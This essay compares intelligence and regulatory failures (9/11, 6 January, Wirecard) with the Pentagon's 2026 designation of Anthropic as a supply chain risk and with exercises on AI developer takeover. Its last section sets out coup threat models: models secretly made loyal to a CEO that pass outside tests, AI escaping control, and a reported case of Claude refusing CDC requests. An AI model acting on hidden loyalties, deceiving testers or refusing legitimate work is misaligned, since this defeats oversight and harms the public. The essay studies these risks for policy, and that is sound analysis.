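US agencies missed several chances to find Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers. The CIA had known since early 2000 that he had an American visa. On 11 June 2001, a CIA analyst who knew this met FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole. Nobody asked the analyst what he knew about Mihdhar, and he did not volunteer it. An FBI analyst at the same meeting withheld intercepted messages because they carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators. Mihdhar received a new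 visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July. FBI headquarters learned on 22 August that he had entered the country, but did not send its written request for a search until 28 August. It marked the request "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days to respond, and the attacks came 14 days after the request was sent.

The Los Angeles Times' *Counter-Terrorism Was a 'Backwater'* explains that the "wall" restricting information sharing was itself meant to prevent abuse, by stopping prosecutors from using broad intelligence powers to build criminal cases. Officials came to believe that it restricted more than it did. The commission concluded that those searching for Mihdhar had misunderstood the rules, which would have let criminal investigators help find him.

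The 9/11 Commission may still have been too confident that better information sharing would have stopped the plot. It admitted that it could not tell whether the summer's alarming reports were about these attacks, and most of them pointed to attacks overseas. Its finding about responsibility is more secure because it rests on what officials did. The commission found that no one was "firmly in charge of managing the case", with the power to draw on information from any agency and assign tasks to each.

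A dangerous American company could fall into a similar gap between the CIA and the FBI. The reforms after 2001 were designed for terrorism and do not obviously help with this. In August 2026 the House intelligence committee published a 52-page review of the reforms, and committee member Dan Crenshaw said things were "way better because of the reforms". Columbia Gorge News agreed that agencies now work together more closely, but said the reforms had not solved the harder problem of deciding which threats deserve attention.

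### Warnings before the attack on the Capitol

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. A June 2023 report by the Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, based on internal emails, found that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office had received many warnings. In December, the FBI received a tip that the Proud Boys, a far-right group, were coming to Washington and that "their plan is to literally kill people". By 3 January, the bureau knew of online calls to bring guns and storm the Capitol. Homeland Security staff saw people sharing a map of the building, and one wrote to another that people were going to try to hurt politicians.

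Very little of this became a formal warning. The FBI issued two short documents about 6 January, both from field offices outside Washington on the evening before the attack. It did not send them to all its federal partners. Over the previous year, Homeland Security's intelligence office had published 15 general reports on the threat of violence, but none specifically about 6 January. At 8:57 on the morning of the attack, a senior watch officer at the department wrote that there was "no indication of civil disobedience".

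The Senate staff gave several reasons. FBI officials dismissed each threat as not credible by itself and did not consider what the threats meant together. They expected fights between protesters and counter-protesters, as at earlier rallies. The head of intelligence at the FBI's Washington office confused the standard for investigating a tip with the much lower one for passing it on. The FBI also changed the supplier of its social media monitoring tool on 1 January, and its Washington staff complained that the new searches were not ready. After the attack, an FBI official told senators that the bureau had no authority to monitor public posts, although its own rules allowed it to.

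Homeland Security's intelligence office, by contrast, held back because it had been publicly criticized for overreaching. During protests in Portland in the summer of 2020, its leaders had pushed staff to report almost anything related to violence. The office compiled at least 34 dossiers on arrested protesters and improperly issued three reports about journalists. After the criticism, new leaders told staff to report only threats they were confident were real. Some staff later described a "pendulum swing", and one wrote to a colleague on 3 January 2021 that "our threshold is just very high now".

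The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2024) was less critical of the FBI, finding that it had recognised the potential for violence and taken appropriate steps given that its role was only a supporting one. But before 6 January the FBI had not asked all its field offices what their informants knew, which its deputy director called a "basic step that was missed". It did make such a request for the inauguration two weeks later. After the attack it told Congress, wrongly but not deliberately, that it had done so for 6 January too.

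Twenty-six FBI informants were in Washington that day, only three of them at the FBI's request. Four entered the Capitol and 13 others entered the restricted area around it. The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had undercover employees in the crowds, or that it had authorised any informant to break the law. Answering these questions, which had become the subject of conspiracy theories, required access to informants' files.

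The two reports differ most over whether the FBI kept important information to itself. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that the FBI had failed to share tips and to warn its partners urgently. DOJ OIG found no potentially critical intelligence in the FBI's possession that other law enforcement agencies did not already have or know about. Both findings can be true, because an agency may know of a threat from scattered sources without anyone telling it to prepare for an attack. The inspector general's full report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Its Confidential Human Sources* (2024), also found that field offices did not adequately share some informants' reports with the Washington office, or that the Washington office did not adequately follow them up. Just Security noted that one informant told his handler on 29 December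 that he would travel to Washington with about 100 Proud Boys, including their national leader.

The Senate staff have the better argument about warnings. Jurecic and Reynolds (2023) point out in *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6* that the day before the attack, the Washington office's intelligence chief wrote that the event had "huge potential to be a hot mess". Yet her office issued no intelligence report about it. A warning might not have changed the outcome, because the Capitol Police's own intelligence unit had written on 3 January that Congress itself was the target, and the police were still badly unprepared.

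### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined Germany's leading share index in 2018. On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspicions of forged contracts at its Singapore office, and the share price fell sharply. The financial regulator, BaFin, treated Wirecard as the victim. In February it banned investors for two months from new short selling, or betting that the price would fall, in Wirecard shares. It had never imposed such a ban for a single company before. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists for suspected market manipulation.

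BaFin had some reason for suspicion, because short sellers profit when bad news appears and Munich prosecutors had passed on an allegation, though it came from Wirecard, that journalists were involved in blackmail. Landgraf, in *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, calls the connection between the prosecutors and BaFin "fatal".

In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be in trust accounts in the Philippines, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021). The company filed for insolvency within days, and prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

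A parliamentary inquiry into Wirecard began work in October 2020 and published its report the following June, according to a research paper for the Bundestag (2021). BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* reports that lawmakers partly blamed a "siege mentality with regard to foreigners" and "the longing for a digital national champion". Opposition parties had an interest in embarrassing the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, who was running for chancellor that year. The diagnosis is still plausible, because Wirecard's loudest critics were a British newspaper and foreign investors. It also fits the experiments in which people perceived less threat from those who shared their identity.

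BaFin's powers were also lopsided, because it could stop people from betting against Wirecard much more easily than it could check whether they were right. The finance ministry (Bundesfinanzministerium) explained that BaFin supervised only Wirecard's bank, not the whole group. A private body reviewed listed companies' accounts and depended on their cooperation. When BaFin asked that body to examine Wirecard in February 2019, the body assigned essentially one person to the job.

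The Bundestag also asked the inquiry to examine Wirecard's links with foreign governments, because of the company's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek. He fled through Austria to Belarus as the company collapsed, and later turned up in Moscow. The Financial Times reported that in 2018 he had shown traders in London secret documents containing the formula for the Russian nerve agent Novichok. German intelligence officials said they had known nothing of his Russian ties before the collapse. That may be true, but it is also a convenient answer for a service that missed a suspected agent at one of the country's 30 leading listed companies. Wirecard also had a connection to the intelligence services through Klaus-Dieter Fritsche, who had recently overseen them from the chancellor's office and in 2019 helped the company get a meeting there.

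A London court later heard that from August 2020 Marsalek directed a group of Bulgarians in Britain who spied for Russia. He did this mostly through messages to their leader, Orlin Roussev. The group followed journalists across Europe and planned to spy on phones at an American base in Stuttgart where they believed Ukrainian soldiers were training. Three members pleaded guilty, a jury convicted three more in March 2025, and the judge sent all six to prison that May. Marsalek was not on trial. The case is strong evidence that he worked for Russian intelligence after he fled, but not that he did so while running Wirecard. However, a group of European news organisations reported in 2024 that Russian military intelligence had recruited him about ten years earlier.

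Wirecard is a rare case in which investigators examined how both a state's financial regulator and its intelligence services had treated a celebrated company, although Wirecard could not have overridden the German government and was not a strategic threat.

### Which step failed

| Case | Error | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | False alarm | Judging, since the FBI took dissent for danger, and authority, since it ignored legal limits |
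| Operation CHAOS | False alarm | Authority, since the CIA judged correctly but worked outside its charter |
| 11 September attacks | Miss | Judging where the attack would come, and acting at home |
| Capitol attack | Miss | Judging the threats together, and acting by issuing warnings |
| Wirecard's critics | False alarm | Judging |
| Wirecard's accounts | Miss | Judging, and authority over the whole group |
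| Marsalek's Russian ties | Miss | Noticing, if the services' account is true |

Marsalek's case is the only one in which the agencies apparently noticed nothing. Agencies probably miss dangers more often than this suggests, because dangers that nobody saw leave few files.

### Do cures for one error produce the other?

The best evidence that security agencies struggle with domestic threats comes from Homeland Security's intelligence office. It went from reporting too much to reporting too little within about six months, and staff blamed the reaction to their reporting on the 2020 Portland protests. The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators is another example of agencies holding back. Agencies can also go from holding back to overreaching. After September 2001 the NSA began to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 an official privacy board could not find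 one case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

But in both 2001 and 2021, officials thought the rules were stricter than they were. Better training could have prevented some of these misses without new surveillance. Without changing the threshold for suspicion, the FBI could also have asked its field offices what their informants had already reported, logged every tip as its policy required, and put one person in charge of the search for Mihdhar.

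Wirecard is harder to reconcile with the idea that agencies swing between overreaching and holding back, because BaFin did both at once. It suspected the company's critics because it believed the company. More scepticism of Wirecard would have made BaFin less likely to accuse innocent journalists and more likely to catch the fraud. Officials could make the same mistakes with an AI developer if they relied on it to tell them which of its critics were dangerous.

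The trade-off between overreaching and missing threats is most serious when the evidence is still ambiguous after an agency has reviewed all of it. In 2020, Homeland Security's leaders chose to risk missing threats by telling staff to be confident before they reported anything. Staff applied the instruction even to threats that their office's written guidelines required them to report.

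## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, the first known use of the designation against an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts, so the government had to file its internal reasoning within months. Official inquiries have often taken years to obtain such records.

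### Two definitions of the risk

One of the two laws Hegseth used is section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from a time when Congress worried that a globalised computer industry left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, for example by maliciously adding unwanted functions. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for an earlier version referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

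Section 3252 does not give a supplier the usual chance to defend itself before it loses government work, presumably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign. Instead, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

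The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose relevant part is section 4713 of Title 41. It covers the risk that "any person," not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Companies must challenge a designation under this section in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

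Section 3252 would be hard to apply to a supplier that sells software designed to reject commands to fire weapons, if the supplier is open about this and means the country no harm. Under the 2018 Act, a court would have to decide whether building in that restriction counts as manipulating the product.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, against the Swiss software company Acronis in September 2025.

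### From security clearance to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

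In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Amodei also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

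The dispute worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 and an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that anyone at Anthropic who followed the official statements had good reason to ask. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

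Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. But he said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

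Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, saw the two threats as contradictory because one implied that Anthropic was essential and the other that it was a danger. They are easier to reconcile than she suggests, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and depending on it is most dangerous when it is both. But it would make little sense for officials to compel a company to supply software if they feared the company would secretly sabotage it. Hegseth did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Act could override a supplier's terms of use.

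### The designation

Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

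The written justification came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March. Before then, the Pentagon's files contained no record of a supply chain concern about Anthropic. The company received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

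The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In April, however, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it had released only to selected organisations. The NSA had reportedly begun to use the model.

### The case for the Pentagon

Michael argued that Anthropic had become riskier in stages, as it insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, became hostile in the press, and questioned how the military had used Claude. He later explained that the claim about approving operations referred to a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is right,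 a commander might have needed the company's permission in the middle of a battle, which would be a serious constraint even if the company always gave it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) that setting the terms of war is a job for the federal government, including Congress, and not for any company. A soldier can appeal to a superior and voters can remove a president, but neither can overrule a supplier's usage policy.

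The government also argued that it had to trust whoever trained its models. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its answers, so a developer might build in behaviour that tests would miss. Michael at first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments.

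Government lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and nothing in the record suggests that it thought the refusals were malicious. Still, the incident shows how a developer's safety choices can interfere with officials' legitimate work. Lawfare considered the designation legally weak but thought Claude raised some real concerns about reliability.

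### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic answered that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. A customer who dislikes the term can decline to sign. The company had stated its objections for months and had offered to help the Pentagon stop using its products, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

Anthropic also had a strong answer on the technology. An installed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. These tests may miss problems, but that is true of every developer's models. By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government also did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's existing software had found anything malicious.

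The company's other main argument was that the government had punished it for speaking out. In his memorandum, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". If public disagreement can get a supplier labelled a security risk, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about dangers they understand better than anyone else. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about its risks. Anthropic estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

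### Two courts disagree

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September.

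| Question | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new version | Yes, by training new versions, which the Pentagon will need |
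| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, because the Pentagon showed no urgency | No, because the Pentagon had to move quickly |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different wording of the two laws explains much of this. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Once Hegseth had identified a risk, he could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

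Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words in the Act, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. On that reading, the Act would not cover a contractor that honestly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

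Henderson's warning matters because every AI developer shapes its models' behaviour through training. On the majority's reading, any developer that trains a model to refuse something could be manipulating its product. A secretary would still have to show a risk to national security, but the two judges in the majority suggested at the hearing that this might not be hard. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that they seemed to consider AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier sufficient.

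The statutes' wording cannot explain the disagreement over whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's best evidence that it did not is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered no penalty until it refused the contract term. But the two limits had been in place for about two years without alarming anyone, and Michael listed the company's publicity among his reasons. The refusal could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, had to stop using it too.

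Lin granted only part of what Anthropic asked for. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample. Unless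 a court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 Act stays in force.

### Fast action and a thin assessment

Hegseth issued his formal determination only seven days after his ultimatum. American officials can therefore act against a domestic company almost as quickly as Ukraine's president did against Kolomoisky, and far faster than the courts broke up AT&T. But they were responding to Anthropic's terms of use, not its power. Michael's memorandum was about what the company might do to software it had sold to the Pentagon, and other officials soon sought access to Anthropic's most capable model.

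The designation would also do little against a company that really was a strategic threat. It stops the Pentagon from relying on the company's products, which is useful if the company might withdraw or corrupt them, but the company can still train more powerful models and sell them to everyone else.

Of the four steps, judging was the weakest. The counterintelligence agency had spent 18 months deciding whether to trust Anthropic with secrets, and Michael produced the case against it in one business day. The earlier approval did not settle the matter, because vetting for a clearance does not test whether a company will later insist on awkward contract terms. But the regulations assigned the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence chief, and Michael wrote it instead. He said that a reorganisation in 2025 had given his office this job for AI. Even if that was proper, he was judging whether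 Anthropic was dangerous while negotiating with it for better terms.

The case does not fit the prediction that agencies will be timid with companies that can retaliate. Anthropic sued five days after it received notice, and it had the money and allies to fight for years. One possible explanation is that the president had already condemned the company in public, so officials had more to fear from holding back than from a lawsuit. Another is that the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the break was happening. By contrast, defence officials had protected AT&T when they had no substitute for it.

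### Whether Anthropic held a veto

Some of the Pentagon's defenders would object that a private company was telling an elected government what its armed forces could do, and that officials rightly recognised this as a limit on the state's power before the state became too dependent to resist. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument does not depend on Anthropic's limits being bad, because another developer might forbid the military to use its models to defend a particular ally, much as Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea.

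A supplier can't veto what its customer does if the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Anthropic was offering to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also protected Americans from a possible abuse of government power. That protection would be most valuable under a president who wanted to use AI to watch his opponents, and such a president would also be the most likely to call the limit a threat to national security.

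The contrary reading would be much stronger if one developer's models were so far ahead that the armed forces could not do without them. That company's terms of use would then limit what the military could do in practice, whatever Congress had authorised. But a supply chain designation would also be hardest to use then, because it would cut the government off from the best technology. Compelling the company to supply its models would make more sense, although officials would then depend on systems built by people they had forced to cooperate.

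## Scenarios and exercises in which a private AI developer gains decisive advantage

No AI developer has yet built a lead that its own government could neither match nor do without. To study how officials would respond to such a lead, researchers have written fictional scenarios and run role-playing exercises.

### What these methods can test

A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for readers to find the steps that make no sense. In a tabletop exercise, players act as ministers or advisers, receive a scenario in instalments and discuss what to do. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises about advanced AI, describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness" and reports that his team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year.

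Neither scenarios nor exercises can show how likely a private takeover is. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 17 per cent chance of happening (0.7<sup>5</sup>). A takeover could still be more likely than that, because other scenarios could end the same way.

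Players also respond only to the scenario in their briefing. If it presents China as the rival and an American company as a partner, their failure to suspect the company may reflect the briefing more than their own habits.

### How AI could replace a plotter's helpers

Coups have needed many people to go along with them. In Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could weaken this check in three ways.

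A leader could replace his staff with AI systems that obey only him. A plotter has to worry that a soldier ordered to surround parliament might refuse or warn somebody, but a system trained to obey one person would do neither. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about armed forces, where a head of state could argue that robots should follow the commander-in-chief. A chief executive could similarly demand that the systems replacing his researchers follow him.

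A developer could also build hidden loyalties into the systems it supplies, so that officials believed a system served the government when it served someone at the company. Plotters normally risk exposure each time they approach a recruit, but officials who deployed such a system would be helping without knowing it. Building in these loyalties unnoticed would have been very hard in 2025 because it took so much technical work. Davidson and his colleagues expect it to become easier once AI systems do most of a developer's research.

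A few people could keep the most capable AI systems to themselves. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of planners, weapons designers and hackers, while their opponents had nothing comparable. Anyone who tried to raise a private army today would need many people and a lot of time, so the authorities would notice and stop them. With AI, the work could take less time and involve fewer witnesses.

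A plotter might not need to control most of a country's forces. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that controlling 10 per cent of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This resembles Naunihal Singh's finding that small groups of soldiers can take over a country when the rest of the army stands aside.

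The argument assumes AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and loyal systems are most dangerous once governments and armed forces have adopted them widely. A company would also need electricity, chips and repairs from outsiders until robots could do physical work. Hidden loyalties in systems a government buys seem more plausible than a private robot army, because the government would provide weapons, buildings and power.

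### A chief executive takes power

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes a fictional developer called OpenBrain. In the summer of 2027, its CEO expects the government to push him aside once it understands what his company has. He uses the company's AI to make its next models secretly loyal to him.

Later that year, the president puts OpenBrain under a committee of officials and company representatives, which takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then the models already serve him. In early 2028 the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its rivals' computing power, hoping to stay ahead of China. Suspicious rivals demand to test OpenBrain's model, and the government lets them. The tests find nothing, and officials attribute the remaining doubts to envy. The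 armed forces adopt the model, and the chief executive ends up ruling through a friendly new president.

Kastner's fictional government has all the legal authority it needs and uses it forcefully. But it misjudges OpenBrain, treating it as an asset against China, and so makes the company stronger.

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if humans keep control of AI, there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive will use it to become dictator. If the chance of humans keeping control were 50 per cent, the overall risk would be 1 to 10 per cent. The guesses cover any route to dictatorship by a chief executive, but exclude a group seizing power together. They are the opinions of a small team, and nobody has a track record on this question.

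Kastner's own story depends on more assumptions than the guesses do. One company must be far ahead, its head must want power, developers must be able to give models the goals they intend, and outsiders must be unable to check those goals reliably. Kastner admits that the last two assumptions are in tension. A chief executive who cannot inspect his models' goals cannot be sure they are loyal to him, because a deceptive model would look just like a faithful one. Kastner hopes this might deter some people from trying. He also thinks a suitably worried government could prevent this kind of takeover, and more easily than it could stop AI from developing its own goals.

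The government plays a larger role in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the same group. In one ending, AI escapes human control and kills everyone. In the other, the United States combines its leading AI projects around OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers, who help to catch dangerous behaviour in time. (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Defense Production Act might permit such a merger.) The government acts early enough to stop one executive from taking over, but a committee of company leaders and officials then controls an AI far more capable than any human, and it is unclear who could overrule the committee.

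In some of the cases that Stix and colleagues consider, an AI developer could gain a decisive advantage without anyone planning it. Outsiders now learn how capable AI is largely by using the products that companies sell, so a developer that kept its best systems for its own use might advance without giving them any warning. It could acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced intelligence analysis and cyber weapons, without the limits that elections and constitutions put on states. Corporate wrongdoing usually involves many employees and leaves a paper trail, but a few executives working with AI systems might carry it out with hardly anyone else involved.

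### What officials did in exercises

RAND has come closest to testing how officials would treat a domestic developer with a large lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players advise the president. The players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to achieve, within twelve months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Then a leading American company says it has already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

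The players debated whether the company's claim was true and what was holding AI companies back. They often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and discussed giving developers access to classified data. They also considered how American security would suffer if China reached AGI before an American company. None of the main findings concerns the danger the company might pose to the government, although any lasting advantage from being first would have belonged to a private firm. This omission was more likely because the company in the exercise came to the government for help.

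Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of an exercise with 50 players, 17 of whom were current or former officials. The players faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Their main suspects were China, terrorists, and AI agents that nobody controlled. The right response depended on the culprit, because a Chinese attack would be an act of war, whereas stopping runaway AI would require China's help. Players wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems quickly, but noted that most of the experts work for AI companies. If a developer had been behind the attack, the government might have had to ask that developer to help investigate it.

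European officials faced a sharper conflict with a company in exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer.

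Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of government and turning on a national asset. The players could not reliably test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of how risky it was. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. All this fits the idea that dependence makes officials lenient, and resembles how Germany's financial regulator treated Wirecard. But the developer was not the attacker, so the players never had to decide whether it was an enemy.

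Companies sometimes join these exercises as partners. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that 14 executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft came to the Pentagon for half a day in April 2026. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that they were there to advise the Army on where to invest in automated cyber defences. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army was considering more autonomy for AI agents in wartime after the exercise. That may well be right, because cyberattacks can move faster than people can respond. But some of the participating companies could profit from the decision, and an exercise about a hostile developer would need different participants.

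Other meetings and exercises have focused on different dangers. In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts to discuss which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists the risks they had in mind as misuse, proliferation and loss of control. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises on viruses designed with AI, with 119 participants.

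Officials might respond well to a developer that was trying to overpower their government, but none of these exercises tested that. The choice of subjects suggests that the people who design exercises for governments are thinking mainly about foreign rivals, criminals and accidents.

### Which warning signs would remain

Agencies know what preparations for a foreign attack look like. For months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, satellites photographed its troops gathering near the border. Much less would be visible if the threat came from a domestic AI developer.

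| Sign | From a foreign state | From a domestic AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Troop movements | Visible to satellites | Absent, though large factories for robots or drones would be visible |
| Procurement | Arms orders, stockpiles and unusual imports | Visible for chips and data centres, absent for better software |
| Weapons tests | Missile launches and nuclear explosions | Faint, because outsiders can test only the models they have access to |
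| Defectors | Officers and scientists who flee or pass on secrets | Visible while many employees know what is going on, and fainter as AI replaces them |
| Intercepted orders | Spies can listen to military communications | Absent without a warrant, though a company may keep its own records of instructions to AI systems |
| Rivals' complaints | Warnings from neighbouring countries | Visible, but easy to dismiss as envy |

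An agency may learn very little even from a visible sign. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack by a foreign state. It then sees troops massing at a border, which happens before 90 per cent of attacks but only 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The odds of an attack rise eighteenfold (90/5), which takes the probability to about 15 per cent.

Suppose a security agency thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a developer is dangerous, then sees it buying huge numbers of chips. If 90 per cent of dangerous developers would do this, but so would 80 per cent of harmless ones, the probability rises only to about 1.1 per cent. These figures are invented, but all leading developers need chips, so buying them does little to distinguish a dangerous developer from a harmless one.

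Employees are probably the best source of warnings because they can report what executives intend, which satellite images can't show. But if Forethought is right, there will be fewer employees to give warnings as developers automate their research, just as the danger grows.

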